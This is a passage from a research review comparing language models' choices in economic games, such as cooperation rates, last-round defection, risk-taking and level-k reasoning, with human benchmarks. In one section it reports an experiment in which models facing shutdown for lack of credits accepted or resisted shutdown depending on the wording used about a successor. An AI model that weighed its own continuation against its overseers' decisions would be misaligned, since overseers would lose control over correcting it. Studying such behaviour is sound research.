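Sixteen mostly cheap models played against each other (cross-play), against copies of themselves (self-play) and against fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. The fixed strategies include always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only against the fixed strategies, once each.

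The cooperation rate pools ten games: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three other games about shared resources or costs. Two of the four dilemmas don't meet Gächter and colleagues' second condition, that mutual cooperation must yield the largest total. In the harshest one, a lone defector gets 7 points and the other player gets 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would each get by cooperating. A low cooperation rate in that game therefore doesn't clearly show that a model is uncooperative.

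Affonso had no human players and compared the models with published averages, such as the 37% of people who cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Without the full distribution of human choices, nobody can calculate what share of people cooperate at least as often as Claude Opus 4.6, so the overall cooperation rates can't be scored in bits.

The 37% figure is probably also too low as a benchmark for repeated games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses human data from a 100-round dilemma. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed.

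### Large differences in cooperation only

The models differed little in coordination games, where players usually gain by matching each other's choices. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for games that reward thinking several steps ahead, and about 0.5 when calculated from the cooperation rates that Affonso lists.

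| | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI, small models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash models | Gemini 2.0: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5: 28.5%; Gemini 3: 56.8% |
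| Google, Pro models | Gemini 3: 56.2%; Gemini 3.1: 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative. OpenAI's drop from 50.3% to 1.5% is between a Mini model and a smaller Nano model, but cooperation also fell within each size, from 50.3% to 6.3% for Mini and from 15.1% to 1.5% for Nano. Reasoning may account for part of the decline, because GPT-5 Mini and Nano reason before answering by default, although Affonso's catalogue lists them as non-thinking models.

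Cooperation among the larger models doesn't follow a simple trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with size within a generation. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, also reports that the smaller models in a series defected more. But GPT-5.3, a frontier model, cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini.

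Models' cooperation rates differ partly because their partners behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected. It always cooperated in the first round, and its partners cooperated about 72% of the time. Combining these figures reproduces its overall cooperation rate of 71.5%. Haiku 4.5's partners cooperated about half the time. If they had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to each move as before, its rate would have been about 52% instead of 39.8%. This correction is probably too large, because partners also defect in response to a model's own defections.

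The opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

The same model can also cooperate at different rates in different studies. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's study, and more often after a defection than after cooperation. It cooperated in every round of the ten-round dilemmas in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). The payoffs in that study match those in one of Affonso's four dilemmas, so the difference probably came from the prompt, the opponents or the other games. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter that stood for cooperation could change from one round to the next, which might have confused some models about the history of play.

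Rankings of companies also depend on the method. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write whole strategies for the repeated dilemma and simulated which ones would spread through a population. Cooperative strategies did best among those written by GPT-5.4 Mini, taking over in up to 70% of the runs that started with equal numbers of each type. This measures how well the strategies do when a model is asked to write cooperative and aggressive ones, so it is weaker evidence of the model's own inclination.

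### The last round

An overall cooperation rate is weak evidence of a player's goal, because cooperating is often the best way to earn points in a repeated game. With the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 30 points over ten rounds. One who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32, the most possible, and one who always defects earns 14. A player who only wants points and knows the opponent's strategy therefore cooperates in 90% of rounds, close to the 100% of an unconditional cooperator.

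The two behave differently only in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. The same calculation shows that GPT-5 Nano was not a strong optimizer of its own payoff, since defecting nearly every time against tit-for-tat earns less than half of what was available.

These are the rates that Affonso reports for the first round and the last two:

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
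| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate in round 9. In round 10, the last round, Gemini defected in all 61 of its games, while Opus cooperated in 41 of 72. Gemini switched as one would expect of a player that had cooperated only to earn more points. Opus was not maximizing its own points, unless it failed to notice that the last round is different.

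Affonso calls cooperation a terminal value for models like Opus, something they pursue for its own sake, but allows that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction here. A third possibility is a habit of copying the partner's previous move. Opus played much like tit-for-tat throughout, and doing the same in round 10 would produce similar numbers without any concern for the partner's payoff.

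Choices in the final round can also be roughly scored, because Affonso cites a human cooperation rate of 10 to 20% for that round. If choices are ranked by the partner's payoff, cooperating in the last round scores 2.3 to 3.3 bits. Opus averages 1.3 to 1.9 bits, and a randomly drawn person averages 0.3 to 0.5. The comparison is somewhat biased in Opus's favor, because some of its scripted partners cooperated unconditionally, while people usually face partners who have begun to defect.

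Gemini's defection in the final round scores at most 0.3 bits when measured by its own payoff, because 80 to 90% of people also defect, even though this is the behavior that looks most like deliberate pursuit of points. The evidence for a goal is the change in Gemini's behavior between rounds 9 and 10, when little changed except the incentive.

Pal and colleagues ran a similar test with five models, which played each other and themselves. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, the full-size GPT-5 cooperated for the first nine rounds of every game and defected in the tenth, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated to the end. Affonso, by contrast, found almost no cooperation in the smallest model of the GPT-5 family.

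Claude Sonnet 4 was also insensitive to other incentives. It followed the same strategy whether the game had a 1% or a 50% chance of ending after each round, although cooperation is much less worthwhile when the game is likely to end soon. This looks more like following a fixed rule than trying to earn points.

Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defect. That would be a poor strategy against tit-for-tat, so the instruction seems to have changed their behavior without making them better at earning points.

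Gemini 3 defected in the last round of Affonso's games, but it cooperated to the end with generous partners who had good reputations in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, so its last-round defection is not a fixed trait.

### Expectations about trustworthiness

A model may also cooperate less because it predicts that others will cooperate less. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured such predictions in 20 models. They showed a model five past trust games and asked what fraction of the money the second player would return next time. They then used the answer to generate five new games, showed those to the model and asked again, 30 times in a row. Because each round passes on only five games, the starting point gradually loses its influence and the answers settle into the model's prior, which is its prediction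 before it sees much evidence.

The researchers ran this procedure 270 times per model and compared the answers with the meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, in which people return 37.2% on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast predicted smaller returns than people make. The answers from two open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, had two peaks.

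These answers are predictions about another player, so a model could expect little from others and still return a lot itself. Yan and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4.1 play the second player. Its own prior predicted its returns slightly better than the human distribution did, with a typical error of 0.119 against 0.127. The human standard deviation of 0.114 appears to describe the averages of whole experiments, which vary less than individual people do, so a model that matches it closely may still have a narrower range than a group of players.

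Low expectations could account for some defection without selfishness, as with o1 in the previous section.

### Models released since mid-2026

The newest frontier models in such experiments are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) told each model that it had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages of credits for itself and another model. The exchange rate varied between offers, which showed how many credits the model would give up for each one the other received. Varying the rate avoids the problem with the dictator game, in which a payoff weight of 0.5 fits every split.

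Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any other model as much as credits for itself, a weight of about 0.5. It mostly behaved the same way whether or not the prompt said future partners would see its decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol valued others' credits equally only if the prompt described the other model as its continuation, as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals. It gave more when its decisions were public, so part of its cooperation served its reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol.

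Sol's generosity toward copies is hard to reconcile with a stable goal. It often accepted its own shutdown when 10,000 credits would go to its "continuation", but hardly ever when they would go to a "fork", although the two descriptions differed only in that word. Perrault and Wilder doubt that current models have dispositions that carry over from one setting to another.

Another experiment, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), separates generosity from habit with a game in which contributions can be useless. Six players have 40 units each and can pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their savings with a stated probability. When that probability is zero, contributing reduces a player's savings and helps nobody.

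GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, contributed nothing in that case. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20.0 units on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 20.9, Qwen3 235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4. When told that only their own cash mattered, Haiku contributed just 0.3 and Gemini 1.4, but Grok still contributed 36.7. Altruism cannot explain these contributions, because they benefited no one. Twenty units is an equal share of the target, so Haiku and Gemini probably followed the rule "pay your share".

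Qwen's behavior also shows that a drop in the last round isn't necessarily strategic. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of six Qwens almost always missed the target and risked losing their savings. Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed the money as when it did not.

### The claim that chat-tuned models are altruistic

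A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, citing results for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. That description was fair for the early chatbots and still fits some small open models. Gao and Raffo found that Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, with fixed or changing partners, despite a prompt to maximize its points. Gemma 7B and Falcon 7B also cooperated in more than 87% of rounds. But Microsoft's small Phi model cooperated only 28% of the time with a fixed partner, half as often as people.

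The claim is wrong for chat-tuned models in general. All 25 of the models in Affonso's study are chat-tuned, and 11 of them cooperated less than the 37% rate for people in one-shot games. Nineteen fell below the 56.1% rate for people with a fixed partner. Chat tuning may push some models toward cooperation, but other parts of training, or differences in the tuning itself, can evidently outweigh that effect.

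The most cooperative models in that study aren't purely altruistic either. A player who cared only about the partner's payoff would cooperate whatever the partner did, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection. GPT-4 in 2023 usually went back to cooperating even after two defections. Opus resembles the conditional cooperators common among people, except that it keeps cooperating when the game is about to end.

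Many models don't have a single place on the scale. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy. The models therefore seem to act on how likely the partner is to make the same choice, not on any special concern for copies of themselves.

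## Games with a best answer: bomb risk, 11–20 and guessing a share of the average

Scoring a dictator's gift requires an assumption about what the dictator values. Three other games require fewer such assumptions. In the bomb risk game, a player opens boxes to earn money and has no partner to treat fairly or unfairly. In the 11–20 game and the guessing game, players try to anticipate each other's numbers, and the prize is set by the rules. If the goal is more or less given, a player's rank among people should come closer to measuring how well the player pursues it.

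### Bomb risk

One of 100 boxes contains a bomb. The player decides how many boxes to open, earns a fixed amount for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. A player who opens k boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100 and then earns k times the fixed amount, so the expected value, in units of that amount, is k(100 − k)/100. This equals 25 − (k − 50)²/100, which reaches its maximum of 25 at 50 boxes. Small deviations from 50 reduce the expected value only slightly, and opening 40 or 60 boxes still earns 24 on average, but opening a single box earns only 0.99.

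GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly opened 50 boxes when Mei and colleagues tested them in 2023. The five chatbots that Xie and colleagues tested differed much more from one another. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 mostly opened 50, but Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 35.46 and GPT-4o averaged 14.06. Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened fewer than 50 boxes in 44% of its answers and more than 50 in 46%. Opening 35 boxes earns about 23 on average, while opening 14 earns about 12, less than half the highest possible average.

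People's choices vary widely, and one distinct group opens a single box, but the most common human choice is also 50. In the calculated Turing test, Llama won 78.5% of its comparisons with students, tied 21.5% and lost none, so it must have opened 50 boxes every time, and about 21.5% of the students must have done the same.

An exact maximizer of expected winnings therefore makes the most common human choice, and it can score at most 2.2 bits. A randomly drawn student averages at most 1.1 bits, so the maximizer's lead is at least 1.1 bits. That lead is larger than the prisoner's dilemma allows, but far too small to distinguish a maximizer from the many people who also open 50 boxes.

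Opening 50 boxes doesn't require any calculation either. Llama also chose half of the available money in most of the other games, and a program that always chose half would play bomb risk perfectly. Adding a second bomb would distinguish calculation from a habit of choosing half, because the best number would drop to 33 while a player with the habit would still open 50.

Mei and colleagues tested how the models reacted to bad luck. After a bomb went off, GPT-3.5 tended to open fewer boxes in the next round, although the rounds were independent. People did the same to a lesser extent. GPT-4's usual choice stayed at 50, but its answers varied more. One would expect this from a model that maximizes expected winnings with occasional errors, but a habit of choosing 50 could be just as stable.

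GPT-4o's choice of 14 boxes may reflect caution rather than weak optimization, because maximizing expected value is the right goal only for a player who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a player values winnings of x at x^a, where a smaller a means a stronger dislike of risk. The best number of boxes is then 100a/(1 + a), which is 50 for a = 1, about 35 for a = 0.55 and about 14 for a = 0.16. GPT-4o could therefore be choosing the best number for a very cautious player. Xie and colleagues found that its predecessor, GPT-4, had already become more risk-averse between an older checkpoint and the January 2024 one. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's newer models had lost the ability to find the maximum of a simple formula.

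Models are more cautious than people in some studies and less cautious in others. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, found that two models were more risk-averse than the people who answered the same survey, though OpenAI's o1-mini was closer to them than the other model. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that some models took more risk than people in a betting task. A coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, and players saw how many boxes were red and how many were blue, with ratios from 6:4 to 9:1. People bet more as the odds improved, while DeepSeek and one of the GPT models bet around 90% at all odds. Betting as much as possible whenever the odds are favorable gives the highest expected winnings, so a maximizer would stand out from people in this task, unlike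 in bomb risk.

A stable dislike of risk should also show up in more than one task. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with 100 people on three tasks and, as its title indicates, found consistent risk attitudes in some of the models. For the others, the number of boxes chosen in the bomb risk task would be weak evidence of a general attitude to risk.

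### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to show how many steps ahead people think. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who requests one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on down to 11. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent, and a player at any higher level k chooses the best reply to a player at level k − 1.

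Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows what each request would earn on average against a randomly drawn student from this group.

| Request | Level | Students | Equilibrium | Average payoff against the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
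| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 9 to 6 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

The equilibrium is the one set of probabilities that gives neither player a reason to deviate if both use it. Against an opponent who follows it, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. Against the students, a player who followed the equilibrium would average 20.3 shekels, no more than the students earned, while a player who knew how the students choose could average 23 by always asking for 17.

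The most common human choice, 17, again has the highest average payoff against the students. It has a tail share of 32% and scores 1.64 bits, while the students average 0.84. Asking for 19 scores 0.32 bits and asking for 20 scores 0.22.

Almost everyone who asked for 18 or 19 explained the choice in terms of levels, as did 77% of those who asked for 17. Students who asked for 16 or less often said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as the result of four steps. But some who asked for 17 may have been able to reason further and stopped there because they had realistic expectations of other players. In a related model that Arad and Rubinstein also fitted, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, and everyone above level 3 asks for 17 too.

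### How models play 11–20

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues had eight models play the 11–20 game 1,000 times each, in separate sessions, between February and April 2024. The larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 gave answers at every level and varied more than the students did. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one.

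The paper concludes that the models reason two levels less deeply than people. Against the students, they would indeed have earned about 3 shekels less per game than someone who asked for 17. But several different things could produce a request of 19 or 20:

- A model that expects its opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19, however many steps it could think ahead.
- A model that expects its opponent to make the same choice, perhaps because the opponent is a copy, should ask for 20, since two identical requests never earn a bonus.
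- A model that dislikes risk should also ask for 20, the largest amount it can be sure of.
- A model that cares about both players should ask for 18 or 19. Arad and Rubinstein argue that the game doesn't involve social preferences, because undercutting someone takes nothing away from them. But a higher request can let the other player win the bonus. Against the students, asking for 19 adds 26.2 shekels on average to the pair's income (the player's own payoff plus the opponent's expected bonus), asking for 18 adds 26.8, and asking for 17 adds only 24.2.

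When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, Claude 3 Opus mentioned fairness, saying that a larger number would let the opponent gain more. GPT-4 said it was averse to losses. That explanation is doubtful, because GPT-4 made the same choices in a version where every request below 20 costs the same 3 shekels, so a request for 17 gives up no more than a request for 19.

Some of the mistakes were simpler. Both Claude 3 models sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more, and GPT-3.5 sometimes picked 12, 15 or 16 as the highest number that would guarantee a profit. A model that has misread the rules can still be optimizing well for the game as it understands it.

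The answers also depended on the wording. GPT-4 asked for higher amounts in Chinese than in English, and GPT-3.5's answers became less varied when the prompt told it to play as a human or as a rational player. If the prompt included a few sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Only a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had trained on the students' choices produced a distribution they could not distinguish from the human one. They doubt that this result would carry over to other games.

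Bin Tareaf ran the same game with twelve small and mid-sized open models and measured the Wasserstein distance between their requests and those of the Tel Aviv students, as a share of the distance from 11 to 20. One model completed too few runs, so there are eleven results:

| | Distance from the students |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.171 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.218 |
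| Mistral 7B | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.224 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.224 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.284 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.576 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.637 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the distance falls steadily as the models get larger, but the distances don't support Bin Tareaf's description of this as an improvement in strategic depth. A player who always asked for 19 would have a distance of 0.224, and one who always asked for 20 would have a distance of 0.322. The distances of the two smallest Qwen3 models are so large that nearly all of their requests must have been 11 or 12. By the usual labels, these models reasoned eight or nine levels deep, further than any other player in the table. More likely, they misunderstood the game or tended to pick low numbers.

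The distance also doesn't measure how well a model plays. A player who always asked for 17 would earn the most against the students, but their distance from the students would be 0.149, more than twice Qwen3 32B's. No player who always makes the same request can get closer than 0.149, so Qwen3 32B must have varied its requests, and some of them must have earned less than 17 would have.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

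In the guessing game, which economists also call the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player assumes the others pick at random, which would make the average about 50, and so guesses 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

Zero is usually a bad guess against people. In Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, published in 1995, the average guess was 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5. Every guess from 1 to 48 is closer to that number than 0 is. A perfectly rational player who knew these results would guess about 24 or 25 and look like a level-2 thinker.

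The best guess depends on the mix of opponents a player expects. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule. A player predicts what players at each lower level will guess, weights these predictions by how common they expect each level to be, and takes two thirds of the weighted average. Someone who expects half of the others to guess 50 and the other half 33.3 should guess 27.8. If that player learned that the others were more sophisticated, the best guess would fall, even though the player's own ability had not changed.

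People do adjust their guesses in this way. In an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), cited in Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. The human percentile of a guess therefore depends on who the people in the sample thought they were playing.

Models generally guess lower than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. In Nagel's experiment, a guess of 18 would have been 6.5 below the winning number, while the average human guess was 12.2 above it. The models would have come closer than the average person, but if their guesses were based on playing against people like Nagel's participants, they overestimated how sophisticated those people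 were.

The study tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each size concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread over several levels. Guesses mostly fell as the models got larger, with two exceptions. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps down from 100 instead of from 50. It would count as a level-2 player if the starting point is 100, but as less than level 1 if it is 50.

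The other exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, which guessed about 0.9 when the researcher compressed its weights to 4 bits each, 44.5 at 8 bits and 39.2 at 16 bits. The guess closest to the equilibrium came from the most compressed version of a small model, which suggests damage from compression more than deep reasoning.

A low guess might also come from memory, since textbooks and papers have discussed the guessing game for decades. Gao and colleagues asked their models to reproduce the instructions of the guessing game and 11–20. The models reproduced the guessing game's instructions correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts, but the best result for 11–20 was only 2.9%. Teo argues that models retrieve the solutions of well-known games instead of working them out, and so avoid the errors that people make because their ability to calculate is limited.

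Models may plausibly be retrieving their answers from texts about the game, but retrieval doesn't predict a particular guess. Texts that give 0 as the solution usually also explain that people guess much higher, so a model that remembered them well could answer 0, 22 or 33. Changing the number of players would be a better test. With two players, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can't lose. A model that understood the game should guess 0 against one opponent and something higher against twenty ordinary people.

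### Separating beliefs from optimization

Of the three games, bomb risk is where a human percentile comes closest to measuring optimization. The player has no opponent to predict, so only habits and attitude to risk complicate the result. In 11–20, a percentile mostly measures what the player expects of the opponent. In the guessing game, it also measures how much the player remembers about the game.

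Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by telling the player what the opponent will do. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They also changed the 11–20 game so that the published answer would be wrong. In their version, players request 50 to 70 points and get a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly one less. The best replies are then 70, 68, 66 and so on, down to 50 at level 10.

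When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen chose exactly the right number in 89% to 91% of trials. Claude did so in only 49% but was within one level in 99%, because it tended to stop one step short when the chain of reasoning was long. When a model was wrong, it had usually reasoned correctly at each step but taken the wrong number of steps. The results were similar in a five-player game where the best reply rises and falls from one level to the next, so a model can't keep subtracting the same number. Claude was again exactly right least often (41%) but almost always within one level.

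These models can therefore follow a chain of ten best replies, whereas experiments with people rarely find more than about four. So a shallow choice by a current model needn't reflect a limit on its reasoning. The models that chose 19 or 20 in 2024 are older and may not have been able to follow such a long chain.

The task was harder when the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices. With the most informative samples, accuracy was still 81% to 91% in the altered 11–20 game, but below 3% in a game about dividing a fixed sum. Most models also failed at the deepest level of the altered 11–20 game. They correctly predicted that the opponent would ask for 52, which made 50 the right answer, but they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

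These requests for 70 may have been good choices, although Zhang and Sarkar count them as errors. The simulated opponents chose partly at random. Under the formula that generated their choices, an opponent at this level asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 50 then earns about 68.3 points on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70. One level earlier, the recommended choice earns about 72.1 points on average, which is still more than asking for 70, and the models mostly made that choice. They may have switched to 70 for some other reason, but they did so at the level where it began to earn more on average.

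## Twelve open models with reworded prompts and altered payoffs

Altering a familiar game, as Zhang and Sarkar did with 11–20, makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. Bin Tareaf altered several games and also tested whether models play differently when the prompt states the same rules in another form. The test collection, SILICA, includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, 11–20, the ultimatum, dictator and trust games, and a naming game in which pairs of players earn points by choosing the same name.

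Twelve open models, with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, played 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card. A run is, for example, ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or 50 ultimatum games. Most models played each repeated game 30 times with the standard prompt and 10 times with each changed prompt. Only one of the twelve, R1-Distill, is a reasoning model. It has 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on the output of the much larger R1. It completed only some of the tests. The Qwen3 models can also reason before answering, but Bin Tareaf switched this off.

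### Testing for a match

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a test can find no significant difference even when a real difference exists, if the sample is too small or too variable to detect it. Researchers often mistakenly read this result as "no difference".

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and asks whether the data rule this out. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would still count as a match. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the calculation for comparing a sample with a fixed value. If a model averages M over N runs with a standard deviation of SD, and the human average is H, the two test statistics are

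t₁ = (M − H + m) / (SD/√N) and t₂ = (M − H − m) / (SD/√N).

The model matches people if t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ is significantly below zero. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, contributed 55% of its points in the first round of the public goods game, with a standard deviation of 10 points across 30 runs. The human benchmark is 50%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points. Llama passes the equivalence test because this interval lies within the 10-point margin. The difference is statistically significant, since the interval excludes zero, but it is too small to matter by the chosen standard. With the same average and spread from only three runs, the interval would run from −12 to 22 points. An ordinary test would then find no significant difference,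 but the equivalence test would not accept a match.

The margin has to be fixed in advance, because any model would pass with a wide enough margin. Bin Tareaf chose 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 7 for the trust game and 10 for public goods contributions, and posted these margins publicly about three hours before the first run.

### How well the models matched people

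| | Human benchmark | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution to the public good | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Final-round contribution to the public good | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |

Bin Tareaf concludes that models reproduce how human interactions begin but not how they develop. However, the only test that most models passed is the only one in the table where the human benchmark is half. Seven of the twelve models offered between 47% and 51% in the ultimatum game and failed that test. Qwen3 14B contributed exactly half in both the first and last rounds and offered half in the ultimatum game. A program that always chose half would pass the first test in the table and fail the next three, so a habit of choosing half explains much of this pattern.

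One of the eight matches was also very close to failing. Qwen2.5 7B contributed 40% with almost no variation, which is right at the edge of the margin.

These tests compare only averages. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 that Li and Shirado tested would easily have passed the dictator test, even though few people give the amounts it gave.

In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated 73% to 100% of the time, and the other two cooperated 7% and 0% of the time. The human range comes from averages across many studies and may be too low for ten rounds with the same partner. But none of the twelve models was close to the 56.1% cooperation rate in Gao and Raffo's human data either.

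Contributions to the public good rose over the ten rounds in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in one. When a program with a few lines of rules played by contributing if others did, its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. Another program, also a few lines long, learns to repeat whatever has paid off. It cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the human range, while every language model was outside it.

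The models also responded differently from people when they could spend points to punish each other. Each point spent took 3 points from another player. In human groups this option raises contributions, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53 percentage points. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

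### Changes of form and changes of content

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that only present the same information differently, such as using a table instead of a sentence, from changes to the experiment's setup. Bin Tareaf sorted the changed prompts in a similar way and found a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons for changes of form and in 56 of 111 for changes of content.

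Both counts leave out comparisons in which a model made the same choice in every run of both prompts, so they somewhat overstate how often such changes matter. But the 63 nonsignificant changes of form don't show that form made no difference, because Bin Tareaf ran each changed prompt only 10 times and used ordinary difference tests here, with no equivalence test.

Some changes in the prompt's form had very large effects. When only the order of the two listed actions was reversed, Qwen3 14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 points. With the new order, Qwen3 14B would have been inside the human range, which no model reached with the standard prompt.

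The scores in bits are just as unstable. If cooperation ranks first and the students in Mei and colleagues' study are the reference, Qwen3 14B would average about 1.0 bits with the actions listed in one order and 0.3 with them in the other, while a random student averages 0.52. Depending on the order, the model would therefore seem to pursue its partner's payoff either more strongly or less strongly than an ordinary person does.

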